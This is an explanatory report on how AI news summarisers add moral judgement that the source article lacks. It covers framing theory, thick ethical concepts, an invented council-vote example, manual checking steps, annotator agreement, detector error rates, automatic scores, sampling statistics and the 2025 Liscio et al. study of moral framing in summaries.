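# Added moral judgement in AI news summaries: how often it happens and why it matters

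## News summaries, framing and moral wording

A news summary is a short text that gives the main content of a longer article. Journalists have long written summaries as headlines and digests. Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, now write them too, in chat assistants, search pages and news apps. A *summariser* is a language model, or a product built on one, that someone uses to shorten a text.

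An AI news summary can add moral judgement that the original article did not contain. For example, a journalist may report a decision in neutral words, and the summary may call it a betrayal. This fault is less familiar than factual errors such as a wrong date or an invented event. Media researchers noticed summarisers adding moral language in this way while rating summaries for *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025).

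### How a summariser writes

Early summarisation programs scored the sentences of an article for importance and copied the highest-scoring ones into a summary. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) calls the result an extractive summary, made of exact pieces of the source, and contrasts it with an abstractive summary, which contains words and phrases that the source lacks. An extractive summary can mislead by leaving things out or taking a sentence out of context, but it cannot add a word such as "shameful" that does not appear in the article.

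Liscio and colleagues recount that researchers turned to abstractive summaries when deep learning arrived, and at first trained models on collections of reference summaries. Large language models made that special training unnecessary, because a user can now paste in an article and ask for a summary.

The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the instruction, the article and what it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. If the summary so far reads "The council voted to", the most likely next word may be "close", with "shut", "scrap" and "abandon" less likely. The article shifts these probabilities, often strongly, but the model isn't limited to the article's words. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models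 on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) describes the abstractive method as drawing on a whole vocabulary and forming new sentences. Each chosen word also affects the probabilities of later ones, so "abandon" can make "vulnerable" more likely a few words later.

Generated summaries can still copy a good deal. *Not too long do read* (2025), which covers very short summaries of scientific papers, found that some models relied heavily on the wording of the abstracts. But a model could have replaced any word it copied. In that sense every word in a generated summary is a choice, including the neutral ones, even if nobody intended it.

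### Framing and its moral part

The political communication scholar Robert Entman, in *Framing* (1993), defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient. In doing so, a writer promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral evaluation, a remedy, or some combination of these. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, "atheistic aggression" was the moral judgement, and American support for the other side was the remedy. A single sentence may perform several of these functions, and many sentences perform none. Omissions matter as much as inclusions, because readers can hardly weigh an interpretation they never see.

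Every summary involves framing, because it has to leave out most of the article. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) notes that AI news summaries organise information by what they emphasise, as well as listing facts. Limited space makes this worse. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) applies Entman's four functions to AI-written headlines and observes that framing is often most concentrated in headlines. It would therefore be hopeless to ask for summaries without any frame, but asking the summariser not to add a moral verdict of its own is a much more modest demand.

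Moral framing presents people, acts or situations as right or wrong. Liscio and colleagues locate it in the journalist's decision to use morally charged language, or to quote it word for word, when neutral terms were available. A reporter who quotes an activist calling something "disgraceful" has therefore made a framing decision, even though the judgement is the activist's. Liscio and colleagues give the example of a 2002 Kyodo News article that quoted environmental groups condemning an American climate plan. A summary that reads "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but omits most of the condemnation.

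A *neutral passage* is a sentence or longer stretch that reports something without moral wording. The term does not imply that the coverage is balanced, because a neutral passage can still carry a frame. Entman warned that journalists can follow the rules of objective reporting and still convey one dominant reading of events. For example, an article that treats a shelter closure purely as a budget item has framed it, even if the article contains no praise or blame.

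Researchers who sort moral wording by kind often use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of what people moralise about. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) lists five foundations: care for those who suffer, fairness in dealings with others, loyalty to one's group, respect for legitimate authority, and sanctity, the concern with purity and defilement. It compares them to taste receptors, which people everywhere share even though their cuisines differ. Each foundation has a virtue side and a vice side. *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) had annotators label the two sides separately, giving ten labels, because a text that condemns harm may express no care for anyone. The theory is descriptive and takes no position on who is morally right. Graham, Haidt and colleagues also expected the list to change. The questionnaire that Musa, Müller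 and Hopp (2026) are adapting in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* already divides fairness into equality and proportionality, meaning reward according to merit. The labels help to identify which concern a word in a summary invokes. For example, "cruel" belongs to care and "traitor" to loyalty. Only a comparison with the article can show whether the word came from the journalist, someone the journalist quoted or the summariser.

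### Words that describe and judge at once

Moral wording is hard to spot because much of the moral vocabulary of news both describes and judges. A few words come close to doing only one, such as "wooden", which describes, and "wrong", which judges with hardly any description. Philosophers call concepts that combine the two, such as cruel, brave and selfish, *thick*, a label that Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. They call good, bad, right and wrong *thin*. Pekka Väyrynen uses "selfish" to show the difference in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. To call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in some way and that the person put her own interests ahead of other people's.

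Philippa Foot's discussion of "rude" suggests that judgement is hard to separate from description. She argued that anyone who accepts that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect must accept that it was rude. If so, a summariser that turns such a description into "rude" only makes explicit a judgement the description already implied. R. M. Hare replied that people who reject the attitude behind a word can always use a neutral substitute or put the word in scare quotes. Väyrynen develops this reply with the example of "lewd", arguing that one can agree that something was an overt sexual display and decline to condemn it. Foot's answer to this kind of refusal is that someone who dislikes the word "prune" may insist on "dried plum", but the thing they are describing is still a prune.

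John McDowell argued that an outsider with no grasp of the values behind "chaste" could not work out which new cases the word applies to. If he is right, no neutral phrase applies to exactly the same cases as such a word, and even a careful editor who replaces "cruel" with "causing suffering" changes the description as well as the judgement.

Philosophers still disagree about whether calling a remark "rude" can simply state a fact, but a summary can fail on either view. Even if Foot is right and "rude" is simply true of the remark, the journalist could have used the word and did not. A summary that adds it expresses, under the newspaper's name, an attitude that the journalist kept out of the story.

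The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* notes that calling an act murder rather than killing evaluates it negatively. Calling it murder is also a legal accusation, about unlawfulness and state of mind, which a court may not yet have decided or may have rejected. A summariser that changes "killed" to "murdered" may therefore make a factual error as well as a moral one. No court rules on whether an act was cruel, so a similar error with that word is easier to miss. Whether a word implies blame can also depend on context. "Abandoned" need not imply blame when a crew leaves a ship, but it does when a father leaves his children.

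### One council vote, several summaries

An invented example shows how the errors differ. Suppose that a local newspaper's entire report reads:

> The city council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street homeless shelter on 30 June, citing a $1.2 million budget gap.

Now suppose a longer version of the report, with one more sentence:

> Ruth Adler, who runs a housing charity, called the closure "a cruel betrayal of people with nowhere else to go".

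The table sets four possible summaries against both versions.

| Summary | Report of the vote alone | Report that also quotes Adler |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 7–4 to close the Mill Street shelter in June, citing a budget gap. | Faithful | Moral loss |
| The council voted 7–4 to abandon homeless people at the Mill Street shelter in June, citing a budget gap. | Moral addition | Moral addition, and Adler's view is missing |
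| The council voted 7–4 to close the Mill Street shelter. A charity head called the closure "a cruel betrayal". | Invented quotation | Faithful |
| The council took the cruel decision, by 7 votes to 4, to close the Mill Street shelter. | Moral addition | Moral addition: Adler's judgement without Adler |

*Moral addition* is moral wording in a summary for something the journalist reported neutrally. The summary with "abandon" is a typical case: the tally, the month and the reason all match the report, but the verb makes the closure sound like a failure of duty. Broadcasters who audit AI assistants use a related term, editorialisation, for words that are absent from the cited source and imply a point of view or value judgement.

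Attribution changes what a sentence asserts. "A charity head called the closure 'a cruel betrayal'" is a claim about what someone said, and it is true or false like any other claim about an event. A summary is right to include it if the news report quotes the charity head saying this. If the report quotes nobody, the summariser has made up the quotation, which is an ordinary fabrication.

The "cruel decision" summary is the difficult case because it adds moral judgement without adding a moral word. The journalist reported the vote neutrally and attributed "cruel" to Adler, but the summary presents her judgement as part of the news. A program that only compared vocabularies would miss this change because "cruel" appears in both texts.

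The plain summary in the top row is faithful to the short report, but the same summary is deficient for the long one. This deficiency is called *moral loss*, which means that moral wording the journalist used or quoted is weaker in the summary or missing. The loss can be partial. "A charity head criticised the closure" reports that there was an objection but not how strong it was, much as in the climate example.

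*Moral modification* replaces the article's moral framing with a different one. "A charity head called the closure unfair" is a small case. Adler objected to cruelty and betrayal, which would fall under care and loyalty in Moral Foundations Theory, but the summary says she objected to unfairness. A more serious case would be "The council made the responsible choice to live within its means by closing the shelter", which replaces her condemnation with approval.

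Adding moral judgement to a summary is harder to excuse than leaving something out. A short text has to omit something, and an editor might reasonably cut Adler's comment, but lack of space never forces a summariser to add a morally loaded word like "abandon".

### Correct facts, unfaithful account

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a summary contains only what its source supports. By this definition, adding a moral judgement that the source doesn't support would make a summary less faithful, but in practice researchers often apply the term only to facts. The instructions for rating summaries in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) define faithfulness as the absence of factual errors. The checking prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) allows stylistic paraphrase because "only factual content matters".

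Under that rule, "voted 7–4 to abandon homeless people at the Mill Street shelter" passes if the checker treats "abandon" as a livelier way of writing "close". The vote happened, the numbers match, the shelter will close in June, and the council did cite a budget gap. The sentence might still fail, because the same prompt requires the checker to reject information that is not in the source and to be conservative when in doubt. The result depends on whether the checker counts "abandon" as style or as content, and thick words like "abandon" are both.

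Consistency checks more easily miss the loss of moral wording. Under the guidelines in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), a sentence is still consistent with its source if it omits specific details or uses broader terms, as long as it keeps the original meaning. For example, "criticised" is a broader term for "called a cruel betrayal". Such rules suit their purpose, because summaries have to paraphrase and a checker that penalised every new word would fail nearly all of them. Correcting the facts does not necessarily help either. *Cross-platform epistemic verification* warns that a correction system that rewrites too freely may improve factual support while shifting the report's emphasis.

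*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) discusses borderline summary phrases, which a document supports without stating them. In one example, a golf report has Camilo Villegas eclipsing a veteran's hole-in-one, and the summary has him stealing the show with two of his own. A summary can be unfaithful even when its moral judgement is correct, because the journalist did not make that judgement. "Abandon" could be defended as correct if the city has no other shelter for the people who sleep in this one, but the judgement would still be missing from the journalist's report. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) separates warranted from unwarranted changes by comparing summaries with retellings in the voice of an assigned narrator. A retelling may change the emotional colouring of events, since the narrator has a point of view. A summary has no narrator, so under the judging rules every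 departure detected in one counts as unwarranted.

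## Checking a summary for added moral judgement and counting the cases

A checker should read the whole article before comparing the summary with it. Lei, Miah and colleagues (2024), in *EMONA*, required this of the people who labelled moral judgements in their news articles, because whether a sentence judges an event can depend on paragraphs far from it. The checker then follows five steps for each sentence of the summary.

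1. Find the source passage, meaning the sentence or sentences in the article that report the same thing. For "The council voted 7–4 to abandon homeless people at the Mill Street shelter in June", it is the journalist's sentence about the vote to close the shelter.
2. Mark the moral wording in the summary sentence. A quick test is to swap in the flattest words that fit the facts. If "close the shelter" replaces "abandon homeless people", the event stays and the blame goes, so "abandon" expresses a judgement.
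3. Look for support, first in the source passage and then in the rest of the article. A synonym or paraphrase counts if it passes the same judgement on the same act. A fact that would merely make the judgement reasonable does not count.
4. Check who is speaking. If the only support is a quotation, the summary has to credit the judgement to the speaker.
5. Label the sentence. It contains a moral addition if the judgement has no support, or if it belongs to a speaker and the summary presents it as plain news. Note the passage that decided the matter, so that a second reader has something specific to disagree with.

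### Cases that need a rule

A few situations cause most of the disputes, and a count is hard to repeat unless the checkers settle them before they start.

Sometimes the summary's moral word appears in the article but describes something else. Suppose the Mill Street report also mentions a fire inspector who called the building's wiring "disgraceful", and the summary refers to "the disgraceful closure". This is an addition, because nobody in the article called the closure disgraceful. Liscio and colleagues define addition a little more narrowly, as moral language "not found in the article", which, taken literally, excludes moved words. Checkers can code moved words separately so that readers can calculate the rate under either definition.

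A summary also adds moral judgement when it states a quoted judgement as narration, as with the "cruel decision" that was no longer attributed to Ruth Adler. Vague attribution is a lesser fault. "Critics called the closure cruel" turns one critic into several, but it still tells the reader that the judgement is somebody's opinion. A summary can also keep the speaker but distort the quotation. In the Kyodo News article about the American climate plan, protesters said it was "very regrettable" that the United States had taken "a negative stand". One summary in the study by Liscio and colleagues reported that environmental groups had called the plan a "regrettable" and "negative" stand. Both words are the protesters' own, but the summary makes a small moral modification because "negative", which had described the American position, now reads as a second condemnation.

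Closing sentences are hard to check at the first step because they may not correspond to any passage in the article. For example, a summary may end with "The vote shows how easily cities turn their backs on the poor". The checker should compare such a sentence with the whole article and count it as an addition if the journalist drew no such moral. These additions need a separate tally because they don't distort any particular neutral passage.

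A summary can also imply a judgement through what it leaves out. If the article quotes both Adler and a councillor who defends the closure, a summary that keeps only Adler favours her side without adding any moral words. This is better recorded as a loss than as an added judgement. Liscio and colleagues did this when an expert complained that one summary included only the view that a judge was wrong.

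Finally, some words evaluate without making a moral judgement. One of the experts objected to a summary that called some revelations "a blow for the Trump campaign", which the article had not said, and Liscio and colleagues give this as an example of moral addition. Lei and colleagues would probably have left it out, because they treat the statement that a medical policy hurts the economy as negative but not moral, and a blow to a campaign is negative in much the same way. The phrase is certainly editorialisation, but whether it is *moral* addition is arguable, and it should be recorded as such.

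### EMONA, a collection of labelled news

Counting additions on a large scale requires articles with the moral passages already marked. Liscio and colleagues used EMONA for their summaries, the only set of news articles they knew of with moral labels on individual words.

Lei and colleagues took the dataset's 400 articles from three older collections. The first supplied 180 articles on 12 American political topics from left, centre and right outlets. The second supplied 150 from Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*, and the third 70 from 2001 and 2002. The 400 articles contain 10,912 sentences in total.

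Five annotators shared the work and went through each article twice. On the first pass they marked every event, meaning a word for an occurrence or action, such as "speech", "told" or "attack". On the second pass they decided whether the writer, or the speaker in a quotation, passed moral judgement on each event. If so, they chose one of the ten virtue and vice labels of Moral Foundations Theory. They marked 45,199 events and labelled 9,613 (21%) as moral. The share ranged from 16% in the articles from the three named outlets to 25% in the 180 political ones. Three vice labels (subversion, cheating and harm) account for 70% of the moral events, so most of the moral judgement in these articles is blame.

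According to Liscio and colleagues, 54% of the sentences contain at least one moral label, which leaves roughly 5,000 sentences as neutral passages. The annotators set a low threshold. For example, they labelled "empty talk", in a report of a speech by Donald Trump, as an accusation of cheating. In the 70 oldest articles, they labelled 1,399 moral events, 795 of which an earlier project had not marked as opinions. A low threshold suits the study of additions, because a sentence with no moral label in EMONA is then likely to be neutral by most people's standards. But the labels cover only the articles, so somebody still has to label the summaries.

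### How far readers agree

Two careful people will not produce identical labels, and the raw percentage of agreement can make their labels look more consistent than they are. If two people each mark 3% of passages at random, they will agree on about 94% of the passages, because both leave nearly everything unmarked. Researchers therefore report agreement beyond chance, using statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

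The EMONA annotators agreed less on whether an event was moral (average kappa 0.53) than on which of the ten labels to give it once they agreed that it was (0.72). Counting added judgements depends on the first decision, which was the harder one. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found something similar when they labelled 100 political texts for moral rhetoric, deliberately without training or discussion. Any two of the three agreed on about 85% of the texts on average, but alpha was only 0.46.

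Discussion helps coders agree. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) had two coders look for seven frames in news about the 2022 mpox epidemic, with instructions to mark only explicit frames and ignore inferred connotations. The coders' kappa rose from 0.57 in the first round to 0.84 after they discussed their differences. Better instructions also help. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task (not the one on moral rhetoric) with clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the three rose from 0.27 to 0.64. These results are a good reason to write down rules for moved words and closing sentences before labelling begins.

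Annotators' experience affects how many cases they find as well as how consistently they label them. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) studied moralising in German texts, including newspaper texts. They define moralising as using a moral value to support a demand, which is narrower than using moral wording. Two linguistically trained annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 on whether a passage contained moralising. But when five people labelled the same 150 passages, student assistants found moralising in 23–24% of them and experts in 38%. The measured rate of added moral judgement in summaries could presumably vary just as much depending on who checks them.

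Annotators also agree more easily on whether a sentence contains a moral judgement than on which words express it. In the Portuguese part of the tweet collection by Trager and colleagues, two annotators mostly agreed well on the moral labels, but the words they highlighted as the reason overlapped by only about 63%. Counting sentences or passages therefore gives more consistent figures than counting words.

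Some cases will stay arguable under any rules, and Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing a decision. The lower bound counts none of the arguable cases as added judgement, and the upper bound counts all of them. If a checker reads 1,000 neutral passages and finds 20 clear additions and 30 arguable ones, the rate lies between 2% and 5%. For a rare fault, arguable cases can easily outnumber clear ones, so a single figure may mostly reflect how the checker judged phrases like "a blow for the Trump campaign".

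### Word lists, classifiers and language models as detectors

Human readers are slow, so researchers have tried three kinds of software. The oldest uses a list of moral words. Researchers built one such list, the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, by asking people to highlight moral passages in news articles. They then scored each word by how strongly those readers associated it with each moral foundation.

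*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) reports that the dictionary is based on 73,001 annotations by 654 contributors of 54,867 passages from about 8,000 news documents. The contributors did not agree well, with chance-corrected scores between 0.33 and 0.44 depending on the foundation.

A program with a word list looks up each word and ignores the context. Becker and colleagues used a list of 3,000 morality-indicating words to collect their passages, and in the larger part of the collection only 18% of the passages moralised. For example, a sentence about researchers who collect data on child poverty contains a listed word but makes no moral judgement. When Lei and colleagues matched the events in EMONA against an established list, it found only 28% of the moral events, and only 36% of the events it flagged were moral. A list is more useful for finding additions if the program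 reports only the moral words that appear in the summary but not in the article. It then ignores "child poverty", because the article contains it too. The program still misses cases where the summary applies a moral word from the article to something else, or leaves out the speaker who made the judgement.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and takes the surrounding words into account. On EMONA, Lei and colleagues' classifier found 65% of the moral events, and 62% of the events it flagged were correct. The figures for GPT-4, which they only prompted with instructions, were 61% and 59%. The gap was wider for single words. The classifier that Liscio and colleagues trained to guide a summariser scored 47 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines misses and false positives, while their prompted models scored 22 to 24.

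Classifiers lose accuracy on kinds of text they weren't trained on. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) tested a classifier on tweets after training it on either other tweets or Reddit comments. The version trained on Reddit comments missed more moral content and raised more false alarms. The table compares these results. The false-alarm rates for EMONA are calculated from the published hit rates and the 21% share of moral events.

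| Detector | Task | Moral cases missed | False alarms among neutral cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Moral events in news (EMONA) | 72% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | Moral events in news (EMONA) | 41% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | Moral events in news (EMONA) | 39% | 11% |
| Classifier trained on EMONA | Moral events in news (EMONA) | 35% | 11% |
| Classifier trained on tweets | Any moral content in tweets | 18% | 8% |
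| Classifier trained on Reddit comments | Any moral content in tweets | 24% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Any moral content in tweets | 15% | 33% |
| Three language models, average | Single foundations in tweets, Reddit comments and news | 19% | 16% |
| Human annotators, average | Single foundations in tweets, Reddit comments and news | 53% | 10% |

The last two rows come from *Beyond Human Judgment*, which concludes that language models notice moral content that people overlook. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, by the same two researchers, concludes that language models overlook too much of it. Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same collection of Reddit comments, but it missed 57% of the comments that invoke authority in *The Moral Gap* and 17% in *Beyond Human Judgment*. The papers differ mainly in how they decide the right answer. *The Moral Gap* treats a comment as moral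 if any annotator said so, while *Beyond Human Judgment* estimates how reliable each annotator is and infers the most probable label. Anyone counting moral additions in summaries has to make a similar choice about whether to include a judgement that only one reader notices.

The human miss rate was high, at 53%, partly because people chose a different moral foundation from the inferred label, such as fairness instead of care. That mistake would not affect a count of additions, but relying on a single reader still seems unwise.

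When language models check news summaries for moralising, false positives are more worrying than missed cases. Experts found moralising in 38% of the 150 German passages, while language models found it in 59%. Becker and colleagues traced many of the errors to words such as "duty", "right" and "wrong" in neutral statements or inside quotations, and both are common in news. In the mpox study, Claude Sonnet 4 reached a kappa of 0.63 with the human labels, slightly above the coders' agreement with each other in their first round. Two open models reached only about 0.5 and produced many false positives.

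Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, on 14 text-labelling tasks. All but the oldest agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The models also struggled with the same texts as people did. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, a model matched a given person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and 66% when they did not. This suggests that several models could label every text and people could read the ones on which the models disagree.

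But all of these tests concern moral wording in a single text. None measured whether a detector can find a moral *addition*, which also requires finding the source passage and checking the speaker. A language model can attempt all five steps of the check if the prompt includes both the article and its summary, but its error rates will be unknown until someone compares its labels with human readers' labels on real summaries.

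### What four automatic scores measure

Researchers often evaluate summaries with automatic scores instead of labels. Liscio and colleagues used two established measures of factual consistency, SummaC and QAFactEval, and devised two of their own, Moral Count and Moral Divergence. They found no significant correlation between the automatic scores and crowd workers' ratings of moral framing, and how the scores work helps explain why.

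*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses a natural language inference model, a program that estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The method splits the article and the summary into sentences and runs the model on every pair. It keeps each summary sentence's highest score, from the article sentence that best supports it, and averages these scores. In the paper's example, a summary of three sentences has best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The unsupported third sentence lowers the average from 0.985 to 0.67. Splitting matters because the same model gives a probability of 0.91 that the article supports the summary when it compares them whole. A second version replaces the highest score with a small trained component that uses all the scores for a summary sentence. It reached 74.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

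SummaC could register a moral addition, since Laban and colleagues count any new information as inconsistent, even if it is true, but the result depends on whether the inference model scores "abandon" as following from "close". SummaC then averages the sentence scores, which reduces the effect of any one addition. If "abandon" lowers the score of one sentence from 0.95 to 0.60 in a summary of seven sentences, the overall score falls by only 0.05. A slightly wrong date could have the same effect, so the score doesn't show which error occurred.

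*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that uses questions to check a summary against its article. The program picks out noun phrases from the summary, treats each as an answer, and generates a matching question using the summary as context. It discards questions that the summary cannot answer, and another model answers the rest from the article. The program then scores how closely each new answer matches the original, gives zero where the article contains no answer, and averages the results. In the paper's toy example, the Knicks beat the Rockets in the article but the Bucks in the summary. The program generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", gets "the Rockets" from the article, and assigns a low score of 0.20.

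Verbs and adjectives often carry moral judgements, and this procedure tests them only indirectly. For the summary with "abandon", one question might be "Who voted to abandon homeless people?" A lenient model answers "the city council", so the added judgement doesn't lower the score. A stricter model finds no answer, because the article doesn't mention abandoning anyone, and the score drops. Liscio and colleagues describe the procedure in reverse, with questions from the article and answers from the summary. This matters because a question written from the article cannot be about something that only the summary contains.

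Moral Count is simpler. Annotators label the moral words in the article, and the score is the number of those words that reappear in the summary. Different forms of a word, such as "betray" and "betrayed", count as the same word. If the annotators label "cruel" and "betrayal" in the longer Mill Street report, a summary that keeps only "cruel" has a Moral Count of 1.

Moral Divergence compares the mix of moral categories. It takes the share of labels in each of the ten categories for the article (P) and for the summary (Q), and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

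JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log(P/M) over the categories. In the Mill Street report, half the labels belong to harm ("cruel") and half to betrayal. In the summary that keeps only "cruel", all the labels belong to harm. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.31, on a scale from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no category in common.

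Changing "close" to "abandon" in that summary leaves the Moral Count at 1 and the Moral Divergence at 0.31. Adding "heartless" and "shameful" would not change either score. As Liscio and colleagues describe them, both scores depend on words that annotators labelled in the article, and a word that appears only in the summary has no label. The short report contains no moral words, so every summary of it has a Moral Count of 0 and there is nothing to compare for Moral Divergence.

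Moral Count can even improve when a summariser adds judgement. "The council took the cruel decision to close the shelter" earns a point for "cruel", just as it would if the summary had attributed the word to Adler. The scores are still useful for measuring how much moral wording survives, which is what Liscio and colleagues designed them to do. A score for additions would have to start with the moral words in the summary and check them against the article.

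### What to divide by

Suppose an article has 12 neutral passages, its summary covers four of them, and the summariser adds a judgement to one. The rate of moral addition is then 8% of the article's neutral passages, 25% of those the summary covers, or 100% of summaries. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only a percentage cannot tell which rate it is.

The most informative denominator is usually the number of neutral passages that the summary covers, because a summariser cannot distort a passage it leaves out. Dividing by all the neutral passages in the article makes long articles look safer than short ones. The rate per summary is closer to what a reader experiences, but it rises with the length of the summary. If 3% of covered neutral passages gain a judgement, and the additions occur independently, then at least one addition appears in 14% of summaries that cover five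 such passages and 26% of those that cover ten. If the additions cluster in a few summaries, both figures are lower.

Percentages based on expert comments use yet another denominator. In the study by Liscio and colleagues, experts scored five summaries of each article and explained the differences between summaries they had scored differently. The researchers then labelled these explanations, and their percentages are shares of the labels. An expert who gave two summaries the same score did not have to explain anything, even if both contained additions. The share for additions also depends on how often experts mention other faults. If two labels out of 40 concern additions, the share is 5%, but if a better prompt eliminates 20 complaints about lost wording, the same two labels make up 10%. Such percentages can show that experts noticed a problem, but nobody can convert them into a rate per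 passage or per summary.

### False alarms and sample size

Moral additions are probably uncommon in any one passage, which makes automatic counts unreliable. Suppose a summariser covers 10,000 neutral passages and adds a judgement to 300 of them, or 3%. A detector with 80% sensitivity finds 240 of these. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also wrongly flags 485 of the other 9,700 passages. About two thirds of the 725 flagged passages therefore contain no added judgement, and treating the flagged share as the rate of addition would give 7.25%, more than twice the true rate.

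The detectors in the table would do worse. At the language models' average error rates in *Beyond Human Judgment*, the same 10,000 passages would produce about 242 true alarms and 1,562 false ones. Claude Sonnet 4's error rates on tweets would produce about 254 true alarms and 3,182 false ones. Error rates on actual additions could be quite different, but the example shows how accurate a detector has to be before its raw count is useful.

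If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The flagged share consists of the additions that the detector finds plus the clean passages that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Specificity is the share of clean passages that the detector correctly leaves alone, here 95%. Rearranging gives:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

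In the example, this is (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.75 = 3%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the researcher assumes that the detector's false-positive rate is 5%, the formula gives 4.3% when the actual rate is 6% and 1.7% when it is 4%. To measure a false-positive rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, someone has to check roughly 1,800 clean passages by hand. These passages should come from the same kind of article and summariser as the main count.

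People can instead read every passage the detector flags. In the example, reading the 725 flagged passages removes 485 false alarms and leaves 240 real additions. The other 60 additions are scattered among the 9,275 unflagged passages, about one in every 155, so a sample of a few hundred would turn up only two or three. That is enough for only a rough estimate of the total, but the 240 confirmed cases are a reliable minimum.

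Even with perfect labels, a low rate takes many passages to measure. The usual formula for 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected rate and d is the margin of error. For a rate of 3% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 1,100 passages. If the detector in the example labels the passages, n rises to about 4,600, even when the detector's error rates are known exactly, because its false alarms add noise.

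These figures assume that the passages are independent, but passages from the same article are not. A summariser that moralises about one sentence in a report on a shelter closure may well moralise about the next. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of passages per article and ρ measures how alike passages from the same article are. With five passages per article and a ρ of 0.1, the required sample rises from 1,100 passages to about 1,560, from some 310 articles. Small samples are of little use for measuring a fault this rare. A checker who reads 100 independent neutral passages and finds no additions can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%.

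## The 2025 study of moral framing in AI news summaries

The most direct figures on moral additions come from research on the opposite error, moral loss. Liscio and colleagues studied how much of a journalist's moral framing AI summaries preserve, and whether a better prompt would preserve more. They posted the paper in April 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Language Modeling that October. Because they were studying loss, for most of their measurements they took moral wording from the article and checked whether it appeared in the summary. They learned of additions only when eight media researchers explained in their own words why they had scored some summaries higher than others.

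### Five prompts for the same articles

The researchers took their articles from EMONA, a collection of 400 that Lei and colleagues had labelled for moral judgements, and kept 60 for testing. Three models wrote the summaries: Meta's Llama-3-70B, Cohere's Command R+, and a model that the paper calls DeepSeek R1. The third was actually a much smaller model than R1, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. All three date from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers ran each model five times with different random seeds to account for randomness in its word choices.

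Each model received five prompts, all with a limit of 200 words.

| Prompt | Role given to the model | Instruction | List of moral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | News summariser | Summarise the article | None |
| Direct | News summariser and "moral expert" | Summarise it and preserve the author's moral framing | None |
| CoT | News summariser and "moral expert" | As Direct, but first list the morally framed words, then keep as many as possible | The model's own (median 11 words) |
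| Oracle | News summariser and "moral expert" | As Direct, and keep as many of the listed words as possible | From EMONA's human annotators (median 21.5 words) |
| Class | News summariser and "moral expert" | Same as Oracle | From a trained classifier (median 16.5 words) |

CoT stands for chain of thought, which means having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. In this report's terms, Plain is the plain prompt and the other four are preservation prompts.

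The lists give words without their context. For the longer Mill Street report, the Oracle prompt would list "cruel" and "betrayal" as two bullet points, without telling the model that both words are Ruth Adler's. The researchers tried to supply the context by marking the words inside the article or adding the number of the sentence they came from, but the results got worse. They also tried asking for a summary with only content "consistent with the article", which made little difference. They judged these variants informally and with automatic scores, which are poor at detecting additions, so either approach might still reduce additions.

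### Automatic scores

The table gives Llama-3-70B's average scores over all 400 articles. It omits Class because the researchers ran it only on the 60 test articles. It adds BLANC to the four scores from the previous section. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model predict words blanked out of the article.

| Score | Plain | Direct | CoT | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Count (labelled words kept) | 5.75 | 6.20 | 7.06 | 9.86 |
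| Moral Divergence (lower is closer to the article) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| QAFactEval | 3.72 | 3.33 | 3.68 | 3.65 |
| SummaC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| BLANC | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Length in words | 154 | 163 | 152 | 175 |

Articles contain an average of about 19.4 labelled words by the same count, so Llama kept about 30% of them with the plain prompt and half with Oracle, which gave it the labelled words.

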